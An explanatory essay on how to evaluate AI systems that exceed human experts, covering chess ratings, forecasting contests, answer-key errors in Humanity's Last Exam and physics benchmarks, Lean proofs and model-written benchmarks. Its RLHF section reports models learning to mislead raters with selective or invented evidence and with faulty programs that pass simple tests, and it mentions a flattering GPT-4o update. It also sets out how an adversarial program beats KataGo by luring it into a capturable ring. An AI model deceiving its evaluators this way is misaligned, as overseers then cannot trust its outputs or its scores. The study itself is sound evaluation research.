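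## Chess, Go and forecasting, where results decide the score

Chess programs overtook the best human players about twenty years ago, yet people can still tell which of two programs is stronger. The rules of chess determine who wins, so the comparison doesn't require a unit of intelligence or a judge who understands the moves. People can also use results to score AI systems in Go and forecasting, where these systems have caught up with the experts too.

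### Chess after the grandmasters fell behind

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, David Manheim imagines someone in 1970 trying to evaluate chess programs. Mac Hack VI could already win some tournaments, but it was far weaker than a grandmaster. An obvious method was to have grandmasters grade the programs' moves. Manheim thinks this would have worked for decades, because grandmasters could recognise the programs' mistakes and would have ranked the programs roughly correctly. By the late 1990s, the moves that grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won games. A decade later, the programs were all better than the best people, so a move that a grandmaster judged a mistake might have been the best one on the board. Playing against the programs would not have helped much either, since a grandmaster who keeps losing can't necessarily tell whether the opponent is slightly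 better or far better.

People have chess engines play one another and calculate Elo ratings from the results, which extends the scale beyond human level one step at a time. Suppose one engine scores 75 per cent against grandmasters, a second scores 75 per cent against the first, and a third scores 75 per cent against the second. Each step is worth about 190 Elo points, so the third engine is about 570 points above the grandmasters and should score 96 per cent against them. No grandmaster has to play the third engine or understand its moves. According to Manheim, people also know from games between engines that chess programs did not become wildly better than the best humans until about a decade after Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

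When results decide the score, the evaluator can be far weaker than the systems it tests. A short program can detect checkmate by applying the rules of chess, without any code for strategy.

### Draws between top engines

Ratings are only informative if some games have a winner. Most experts believe that chess is a draw when both sides play perfectly, and from the normal starting position the best engines draw nearly all their games. Suppose the stronger of two engines wins 4 games out of 100, loses 1 and draws 95. A draw counts as half a point, so the score is 51.5 to 48.5, which the Elo formula converts into a gap of only about 10 points. A contest saturates when draws hide differences in skill in this way. A perfect player would draw every game even against an opponent that made mistakes, as long as none were bad enough to lose.

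The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the leading contest for engines, gets around this by choosing openings that give one side an advantage and having the engines play each one twice, swapping colours. If the advantage is too small, the engines draw both games. If it is too large, the favoured side wins both times and each engine gets one point. The most useful openings are in between, where the better engine can win with the favoured side and avoid losing with the other. Even so, *Season 26 superfinal statistics* (2024) reports that 52 per cent of the final's games were drawn, and *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports 47 per cent.

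Finding such openings takes strong engines. Jeroen Noomen, who selects them, discovered after one final that about half of his positions were much more or much less balanced than he had estimated on his own computer. For a later final, someone helped him by analysing hundreds of positions on faster hardware with two top engines, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero. Those engines also compete in the tournament, so competitors now help to choose the openings, although the rules still decide who wins.

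In the most recent TCEC final, in April 2026, Stockfish beat an engine called Reckless by 59 to 41 (forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, 2026). It was Stockfish's twelfth title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Under the Elo formula, that score implies a gap of about 63 points, but the gap depends on the openings used. From the normal starting position, the same two engines might have drawn so often that the formula would give a gap of only 10 points. The result is therefore better evidence that Stockfish is stronger than of how much stronger it is.

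### How an outsider beat KataGo

In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The amount of search is counted in visits, and with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

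In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary started with no knowledge of Go and practised against fixed copies of KataGo, first an early version and then stronger ones as it improved. It could get the output of KataGo's network for any position but had no access to the network's internal values.

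When KataGo played without search, the first adversary won by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computers. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and trained a second adversary. This one won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. Even with ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, KataGo lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the second adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

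The adversary wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99 per cent, and it often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. No set of ratings can reproduce this cycle. Based only on its games against KataGo, the Elo formula would place the adversary about 620 points above the superhuman KataGo.

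Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. He then played a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without help from a computer and won more than 90 per cent of his games. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically any opponent. Other people have since used the strategy against several other leading Go programs.

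### What the defences achieved

From December 2022, KataGo's developers had it start a small fraction of its practice games in positions where the trap was already under way. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against a 2023 version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 per cent of its games against the same version at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different form of the same trap.

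In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. One was the developers' own, which by then had run for much longer. A new adversary won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. For another defence, they repeated two steps for nine rounds, training KataGo to resist the latest adversary and then training an adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power spent on the defence, won 81 per cent of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, which is enough for superhuman play.

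The remaining defence was to build a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case the weakness came from the network's design. The new program had the same weakness.

These defences stopped the attacks KataGo had trained against, and new adversaries won less often when KataGo searched more. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, which human players can easily handle once they know about it.

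KataGo's high rating accurately predicted its results against opponents who played ordinary Go, and the rules identified the winner correctly every time. But the choice of opponents meant that the rating didn't reflect the program's weakness. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many people used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training caused it, since a program that plays only copies of itself gains little from exploring strategies it never uses.

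Instead of using a rating, researchers can measure how badly a player can lose. A player's exploitability is how much better the best possible opponent would do against it than against perfect play. Nobody can calculate this for a game as large as Go. A successful adversary sets a minimum for a program's exploitability, but failing to find one may only mean that researchers didn't search hard enough.

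### Events as the judge of forecasts

In a forecasting contest, the organisers set questions that will have definite answers, such as whether a party will win an election. Each forecaster gives a probability, and the organisers wait to see what happens. They don't need to know the answer when they write the question. The answer also can't be in any model's training data, because it doesn't exist yet.

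One common way to mark a forecast is the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect accuracy to 1 for the greatest possible error, as LSE's *Who is the better forecaster* (2023) explains. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − x)²

where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The formula rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70, but 0.25 by saying 50 and 0.30 by saying 100.

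A forecaster's score depends on how hard the questions are. As Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, always being right about whether the sun will rise tomorrow is not impressive. Scores can therefore only be used to compare forecasters on the same questions, and a mistake they all share does not affect the ranking. Alexander mentions one such mistake in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year. Later that year Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.90. Everyone who said 5 per cent got the same bad score, so the mistake did not change how they ranked against one another.

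### People against bots in 2026

The forecasting website Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, a regular contest open to people and machines. In September 2025 the best AI system, built by the British company Mantic, came eighth in a contest to predict 60 events, according to NDTV's *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition* (2025). A year later AI systems took the first two places, the first time an AI had won the Cup. Mantic's system finished ahead of all 676 participants, according to Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026).

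The Russian title describes all 676 as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, but anyone can enter and many entrants answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* shows how much this affects rankings. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd among 1,130 people, but also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such results to exhibition matches, though he works with an AI forecasting company and thinks the machines are now close to the best human forecasters.

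Metaculus also organises a more direct comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, each group combined into a team. It uses a logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, the professionals' lead is

100 × ln(p / q)

where p is the probability they gave to what actually happened and q is the probability the bots gave to it. If p is 61 per cent and q is 50, the professionals lead by about 20 points. That was their average lead in the second quarter of 2025. In the summer of 2026 it was 0.26 points per question, as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports, which is like the difference between 50.13 and 50 per cent.

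If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. The comparison is therefore a tie, though either team could still be slightly better. Individual professionals did somewhat better than the team result suggests, as four of the ten ranked above every bot. This does not contradict Mantic's victory in the Cup, where the bots faced different opponents and questions.

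ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the two had probably drawn level. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. ForecastBench gives forecasters this price. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the forecasters with enough results to test did worse than the price they had received, and that none reliably beat it. A program that copied the price would have matched or beaten them all on those questions without any forecasting skill. The outcome of an event can therefore show that a forecast was good, but not whether the forecaster worked it out or copied the market price.

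### What results cannot judge

Scoring forecasts against real events is slow. Eclibra notes that ForecastBench's questions extend at most one year ahead. A contest on ten-year forecasts that began today would produce its results in 2036, long after developers had replaced every system in it. Good short-range forecasts are some evidence of skill at longer ranges, but nobody can check how far that skill extends until long-range forecasts come due.

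We also see the outcome of only the choice that is made, though a government deciding whether to change a law wants to know what would happen either way. Scott Alexander distinguishes conditional forecasts from causal questions. A conditional forecast might give the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election, and it can be scored only if they win. If they win and the market crashes, the forecast may have been accurate even if their victory didn't cause the crash, since a bad economy might have caused both. Finding out whether their victory made a crash more likely requires a comparison with a world in which they lost.

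The Forecasting Research Institute studies such questions in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Its researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on as often as they like, so they see the outcomes of both choices. According to Alexander, the real world is harder to predict, but the game may still show how much worse AI systems are at conditional and causal questions than at ordinary ones. In the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions.

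Manheim warns that most fields lack anything like an opponent or a checkmate, so people still grade machines by comparing them with human experts. Suppose doctors find cancer in 20 of 1,000 scans, and an AI flags the same 20 plus 10 others. Graded against the doctors' findings, the AI has made ten mistakes, while a weaker system that flagged only the 20 would get a perfect score. If doctors can see cancer in eight of those ten patients a year later, the AI was right about them. But someone has to go back and check, which Manheim considers unlikely.

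Even where results are clear and countable, people may restrict a system in ways that prevent them from measuring its full ability. Manheim considers self-driving cars already superhumanly safe because they have fewer accidents than human drivers. But they have to obey the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they would still be safer than people at much higher speeds.

An AI's treatment advice is harder to judge than its diagnoses. A cancer develops whether or not anyone believed the AI, but a treatment has no result unless somebody tries it. If doctors believe the drug an AI recommends is wrong for the patient, they will refuse to prescribe it, and the recommendation will count as the AI's mistake. A clinical trial could settle who is right by giving some patients the AI's choice and others the doctors', but the doctors would have to agree to a treatment they expect to do harm. The further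 the AI's knowledge exceeds theirs, the more often its best advice may look harmful to them.

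## Exams whose answer keys and graders fall behind

An exam can be marked at once because the people who set it have already written down the answers. But in many academic subjects, the best AI systems have caught up with the people who write the answer keys, so this kind of evaluation is no longer reliable. When a system's answer differs from the key, a marker can't assume the system is wrong.

### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

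Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 questions from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. They released it in early 2025, when leading models were already scoring above 90 per cent on MMLU. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that nearly 1,000 people, mostly academics and holders of graduate degrees, wrote the questions in return for co-authorship and a chance at part of a $500,000 prize pool. The answers are short and definite. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in hummingbirds supports, and another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone.

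The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question only if leading models failed it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions met this condition, and human reviewers chose the final set from these. Early scores were therefore low, at 2.7 per cent for GPT-4o and 8 per cent for o1. In the first version of their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) thought models might exceed 50 per cent by the end of that year.

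The filter meant to exclude easy questions also admitted questions with wrong answers. If a contributor's answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly disagrees with it, and the question passes as too hard for AI. If 5 per cent of the 70,000 attempts came with a wrong answer, nearly all of those 3,500 would get past the models and make up about 27 per cent of the 13,000 questions that passed. Only the human reviewers could remove them. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, these reviewers spent just a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

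### What auditors found in the key

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for scientific research, audited HLE's 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. Ríos (2025) explains in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that FutureHouse used independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Peer-reviewed research contradicted about 30 per cent of the official answers and supported about half. The rest depended on interpretation. Published research can also be wrong, so an answer that contradicts it is not necessarily an error.

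In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some revisions changed only the explanation accompanying an answer, so these numbers do not mean that most of the answers were wrong. But where the researchers changed the question or the answer itself, models typically scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher than before, with GPT-5.2 rising from 14 to 52 per cent.

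One correction by Zhai and colleagues shows how hard it can be to decide which answer is right. In speculative decoding, one model proposes words and another accepts or rejects them. The question was how often words are accepted when the same model does both. The original answer was slightly less than always, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is right for the algorithm itself, though the original answer may well be right when the algorithm runs on those chips.

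The corrections also changed a finding about overconfidence. HLE's organisers had asked models how sure they were of each answer, and concluded that models often give wrong answers with high confidence. GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the questions that Zhai and colleagues corrected. Much of its apparent overconfidence on those questions had been justified confidence in correct answers that were marked wrong because of errors in the key.

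Physics fared worst. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a review by physicists of 98 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. The question or its official answer was defective in 86 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in four, and the model was wrong in only eight.

The physicists repeated the exercise on five other physics benchmarks, where the graders were often at fault. One problem asks for the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight P. The answer key gives √6P/18 and the model wrote P/(3√6), which is equal, but the marking program compared the expressions piece by piece and gave no credit. Across all six benchmarks, they attributed 19 of 308 apparent errors to the model.

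The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the three benchmarks that experts wrote from scratch. CMT-Benchmark covers the theory of solids and liquids, and CritPt contains research problems from most areas of physics.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
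| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The gain on HLE is less impressive than it looks, because it came from Ansari and colleagues removing defective questions. The model went from about 96 right answers out of 202 (47.3 per cent) to about 91 out of 116 (78.7 per cent). On CMT-Benchmark they repaired 29 questions and dropped only one, so the scores before and after are easier to compare.

For CritPt, the physicists did not have the official answers, so they derived their own for the 56 questions they had the expertise to review. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83 per cent against these answers on the original wording of the questions. Its official score was 32 per cent on all 70 questions, so it could have scored at most 40 per cent on those 56. The two sets of experts, with their marking procedures, therefore differed by more than 40 points on the same model and questions, which means at least one set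 was often wrong. The physicists had also seen the model's solutions, which may have swayed some of their decisions.

HLE's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. The testing company Artificial Analysis, in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026), reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent on it. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 per cent on the original exam with tools. Nobody knows how much of the remaining 26 per cent is due to the model's mistakes and how much to errors in the answer key.

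### What a wrong key does to a score

Errors in an answer key hardly matter while scores are low. If a fifth of the official answers are wrong, a model's score will be four-fifths of its true accuracy, provided it never gives the same wrong answers as the key and is equally accurate on the questions the key gets right and wrong. A model that is right on 10 per cent of the questions scores 8 per cent, and a perfect one scores 80. The ranking stays the same, as it did among the models that Zhai and colleagues compared on the full exam. But anyone who takes the 80 at face value will think that the perfect model still has a fifth of the subject to learn.

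An examinee that shares the answer key's mistakes can outscore a perfect one. If the key to a 1,000-question exam is wrong on 50 questions, a perfect examinee loses marks on those 50 and scores 95 per cent. Suppose a weaker examinee answers 970 questions correctly and makes the same mistakes as the key on the other 30. It loses marks only on the 20 questions where it is right and the key is wrong, so it scores 98 per cent.

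Such coincidences are plausible, because the official answers may have leaked into the model's training data, or the question's author may have used a similar model to work out the answer. An audit that starts from the questions a model failed, as the HLE physics audit did, can't find mistakes the model shares with the answer key, because those answers are marked correct. To find them, auditors would have to check a sample of the questions the model passed.

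### Exams near the limit of their authors' knowledge

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, contains the benchmark's hardest problems with known answers. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported. Epoch declared the tier saturated. If 2.4 per cent of the answer key were wrong, a perfect examinee would also score 97.6 per cent.

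A score that high is also good evidence that the answer key is correct. The answers are hard to guess, so a mathematician and a model working separately will seldom arrive at the same wrong one. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argues that even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite list of things AI can do.

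*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a similar exam in theoretical physics. The organisers asked specialists for the hardest unpublished problems they could supply, and kept a problem even if a model could solve it. This avoided HLE's bias towards questions with wrong answer keys. Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers. One problem takes a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions and asks for the result in four. It took one of that paper's authors about a day. Where the answer was a formula, the organisers asked for its numerical value at given inputs, which avoids disputes like the one over √6.

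With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3 each. Without it, the model solved 46. Its score was lower at first because several more of its answers disagreed with the key. Chandra and colleagues took these back to the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. The corrected solutions matched Astra's answers in every case. In the one problem it failed with web access, the examinee has to work out which equation produced a given curve. The problem's author had started from the equation, so writing the problem was much easier than solving it.

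The corrections are credible because the specialists could redo their calculations. But re-examining disagreements does not reveal mistakes that Astra and a specialist shared, which are possible because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems. The wording of two other questions left a convention open, and the organisers widened the key to allow the models' choices. Each agent took the exam only once, so small differences between their scores mean little.

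An exam of this type can only include questions with a definite answer. Chandra and colleagues point out that such questions come late in research, after somebody has decided what is worth asking. In their experience, current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems, and at switching to a simpler one when the original proves too hard. Ansari and colleagues gave agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents fully solved none. No answer key lists the right choice of research problem, so somebody has to judge each choice.

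### When raters take the place of the key

Developers have long used human judgment to train models as well as to grade them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two answers from a model they prefer, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. This rewards answers that people approve of, whether or not they are correct.

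Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured the consequences in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using programming problems and questions about long passages of text. The researchers knew the right answers, but their raters did not and had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. RLHF made the models more persuasive but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. Although nobody had trained them to deceive, the resulting models backed up wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests raters tried.

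The effect on a score can be large. If a model is right half the time, and raters accept 90 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones, they approve 65 per cent of its work. If training raises their acceptance of wrong answers to 64 per cent, they approve 77 per cent. The developer sees a gain of 12 points, though the model is still right half the time.

The models in that experiment were small and the raters were rushed, but later evidence points the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and people in its trials had seemed to like the new version. That case involved flattery more than factual mistakes, so the results of Zhou and colleagues are a closer match to the experiment. Their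 model judges missed more of the stronger models' mistakes, even though nobody had trained those models to persuade the judges.

More time would probably have helped Wen's raters, who could have reread the passage or tested the program properly. It helps much less when the rater could never find the answer. A model had also convinced the physicists who changed their answer keys after seeing its solution. Outsiders can trust that change because another physicist could repeat the calculation. If nobody could, outsiders would be unable to tell a correction from a successful deception.

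### Lean as an examiner

In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can verify an AI's proof without any person having to follow the argument. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, the AI supplies a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone leaves out "positive" when entering this in Lean, a model can refute the statement in one line, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean will correctly accept the refutation, but this does not disprove Fermat's theorem. Lean's definitions can cause less obvious errors. In its standard mathematical library, dividing 1 by 0 gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 when both are natural numbers. A familiar-looking formula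 can therefore mean something different in Lean.

In late 2025 an AI system called Aristotle produced a Lean proof of problem 124 on a well-known list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős had left out a condition in some of the papers where he posed the problem, and the formal version left it out too. Terence Tao explained that without the condition, the problem followed easily from a known result. The proof was correct, but the harder version with the condition was still open.

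Checking a statement is usually far less work than checking a proof. A theorem may take a few lines to state and thousands to prove, though a reader also has to understand every definition the statement uses. In a new area of mathematics those definitions may be long, and if an AI wrote them, people again have to judge the AI's work themselves. Lean also gives only a pass or a fail, which doesn't show whether a theorem was hard to prove or worth proving, so the result doesn't by itself measure ability.

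### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems has no answer key because it consists of research problems in mathematics that were unsolved when Epoch chose them. Instead, each contributor writes a program that checks proposed solutions. This works when the solution is an object with a property that a computer can test. One example is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Anthropic's model Fable helped to find in 2026. The conjecture was that if a set of polynomial formulas meets a certain condition on its derivatives, other polynomial formulas can always undo it. The counterexample is a set of formulas that meets the condition but gives the same output for two different inputs. Anyone with algebra software can confirm both facts without knowing how the formulas were found.

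The examiner's ability therefore does not limit what the benchmark can detect. Burnham, who reviews all the problems, says the bottleneck is thinking of unsolved, reasonably interesting problems whose solutions a program can verify, and that AI systems are not very good at this either. Most famous conjectures do not qualify in their usual form, because settling them may take a proof rather than an example.

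Contributors write their own checking programs, some with help from AI, and a bug in one does the same harm as an error in an answer key. A model that submits many candidate answers is quite likely to come across the bug.

Success on such a problem is strong evidence of ability, since the model has done something that people had tried and failed to do. Failure is harder to interpret, because the problem may be slightly too hard for the model, far beyond it, or impossible. Two models that both score zero could therefore differ greatly in ability. Each problem tests discovery only until somebody publishes a solution, because later models can then learn the answer from their training data.

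## Models that write each other's exam questions

People are running out of questions that are hard for the best models and still possible to mark. Two protocols published in 2026 have the models write the questions instead. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, people still settle disputes, ruling on just one alleged error at a time. SepaRank has no judges and scores models on how well they divide one another's opinions and predict the answers. *How to benchmark AGI* had already proposed an adversarial game for testing systems that might surpass people.

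### When people can no longer set the exam

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, describe a "post-comprehension regime", in which ordinary benchmarks no longer detect improvement among the best models. At least one of four conditions then holds:

- People cannot reliably write questions that challenge the best models.
- Nobody can confirm the right answer, even if a model proposes one.
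- Nobody can judge a whole answer.
- Difficulty labels lose their meaning, because people can't tell a hard question from an ambiguous or impossible one.

The second condition may already hold in parts of physics. When two sets of experts marked the same model on the CritPt problems, their scores differed by more than 40 points.

Critique-Resilient Benchmarking relies on the fact that confirming one mistake can be much easier than confirming that a whole answer is right. Suppose a fifty-page proof uses the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. A critic points out that n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Anyone with a calculator can confirm this without reading the other pages, and the proof fails as written. Marro and colleagues call such evidence a witness. It establishes an error, and a judge can check it against a short excerpt. A test case that makes a program fail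 is another example.

The method works only in fields where a wrong answer usually contains a specific error that can be checked. Answers to questions of taste generally don't, and neither do some claims that an object exists when nobody has constructed it.

In mathematics, Lean can already check a whole proof. Marro and colleagues reply that somebody has to translate the problem into formal language, which can be hard and easy to get wrong. Their other argument, that people have to trust an AI when it writes a formal proof too long for them to inspect, is wrong because Lean's kernel checks every step regardless of who wrote it. The new protocol is therefore most useful for mathematics that nobody has formalised, and for other subjects where someone can show that an answer is wrong by pointing to specific evidence that people can check.

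### How a question becomes a result

In each contest, one model, the benchmarker, writes a question and its own answer. The other model, the answerer, can then attack the question by alleging an error in the benchmarker's answer or by arguing that the question is ambiguous or contradictory. If the judges uphold the attack, the organisers discard the question. This prevents a model from winning with a question it can't answer itself.

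If the question survives, the answerer submits its own answer, and loses if it has none. The benchmarker must either accept that answer or make a specific complaint, alleging an error or objecting that the answer omits too much to be checked. The two models may argue about the complaint for up to five turns each.

All the models outside the contest then vote on the complaint. If the vote is unanimous, the verdict stands. Otherwise, a person decides. If the person can't decide, the contest doesn't count.

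One contest in the trial was about ways to measure the size of a mathematical operator. The answerer gave the formula for the Hilbert-Schmidt norm but called it the trace norm, which is a different measure. The benchmarker pointed this out and the answerer conceded. One judge, GPT-3.5, still ruled for the answerer, even though it called the criticism valid. The other judges upheld the criticism. Because the vote was split, the case went to a person, who could settle it by looking up the two norms.

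The judges have a narrow task for good reason. *QEDBench* (2026) compared how seven model judges and human experts marked whole university-level proofs, and found systematic differences between the two groups. The experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking. A model judge may do better when it has to rule on only one step.

However, the judges rule only on the benchmarker's complaint, so they must reject it if it identifies the wrong step, even if they notice a real mistake elsewhere. The answerer then wins with an answer that the judges know is wrong.

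### Two ratings from one set of results

The organisers convert the results into ratings with the paired-comparison formula, treating the question as the answerer's opponent:

P(answerer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ))

Here β is the answerer's strength, α is the strength of the question's author, and δ is how much harder the question is than that author's usual ones. If β is 2 and α is 1, the answerer has a 73 per cent chance on a typical question from this author, where δ is 0, and a 50 per cent chance when δ is 1. A program estimates all these numbers from the wins and losses, so nobody has to label questions as easy or hard.

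A model's rating as an author combines its skill at writing questions with its skill at finding errors. Marro and colleagues considered separate ratings, but the results can't distinguish between the two skills. When an answer survives, the question may have been easy or the author may have missed a mistake. In the second case, the answerer also gets undeserved credit.

The two strengths had a rank correlation of 0.69 in the trial, but some models did better in one role than the other. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked higher at answering questions than at writing them, while GPT-4o ranked higher at writing them. Marro and colleagues treat only β as a sign of general capability, because a model that writes harder questions isn't necessarily a better model.

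### The trial with eight models

Marro and colleagues asked eight models to write one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, with up to five tries per area. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale produced a valid question in every area, but GPT-3.5 produced only eight. The eight models wrote 271 valid questions in total. The seven other models attempted each one, which made 1,897 contests, and the answerers won 1,226 of them.

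The four models that were best at writing questions were also the best at answering them, with similar ratings. Llama 4 Maverick, Microsoft's Phi-4 and GPT-4o came next, and GPT-3.5 was last. Ratings calculated from some of the questions correctly predicted 92 per cent of the results on the others, compared with 65 per cent for always predicting the more common result.

The ratings also had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three mathematics competitions written by people. This is weaker support than it seems, because the top four models scored above 80 per cent in the competitions and the other four below 30 per cent. A method that separated these two groups but ordered the models within each at random would have an average correlation of 0.76.

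The questions were also too easy for the strongest models. Marro and colleagues later used GPT-5.4 in place of an answer key, and by that measure the top four models answered about 97 to 99 per cent correctly. One of Claude's questions was to find the singular points and genus of a curve from its equation, a standard graduate exercise. So the trial tested the protocol on mathematics that people can still mark. It also suggests that having models write the questions doesn't by itself prevent saturation.

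### Can a weak judge settle disputes between strong models?

Marro and colleagues could not test people on disputes beyond human understanding, so they tested weak models as judges of strong ones. Each of the eight models ruled on the disputes that people had already settled, without knowing which models were involved. The resulting rankings correlated with the original ones at 0.98 to 1, and with GPT-3.5 as the judge, the order did not change. The project's website, *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), informally concludes that if GPT-3.5 can judge GPT-5.2, human mathematicians can judge the next generation of models.

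But the rankings would have been similar with almost any judge. People had settled only 44 disputes about answers, or about 2 per cent of the 1,897 contests. In the other disputes, the panels of models had ruled unanimously, upholding 566 complaints and rejecting 10. A judge that got half of the 44 wrong would have changed only about 22 results. The individual verdicts are better evidence, and the weak models usually agreed with people on these, though there were few cases to compare.

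A further analysis compared each model's ability to criticise with its ability to answer. GPT-3.5 answered only 16 per cent of questions correctly, yet GPT-5.4 agreed with 95 per cent of its criticisms. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. However, the percentage almost certainly covers only the errors that a critic alleged. The critics' F1 scores, which fall with both false alarms and missed errors, are almost exactly what the formula gives for a critic that misses nothing. A critic that reported only the most obvious mistakes would get a high percentage while letting many wrong answers through.

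### Answers that survive but are wrong

The benchmarker accepted the answer in about two-thirds of the contests where the answerer gave one. No judge or person looked at the accepted answers, so a mistake in one would count as a success.

Marro and colleagues estimated how often this happened by having GPT-5.4 look for contradictions between surviving answers to the same question. It found them in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4 per cent), and at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. GPT-3.5's surviving answers contradicted those of each of the top four models in 9 of 62 cases, so about one in seven of GPT-3.5's was probably wrong. Any two of the top four contradicted each other in at most 0.4 per cent of pairs.

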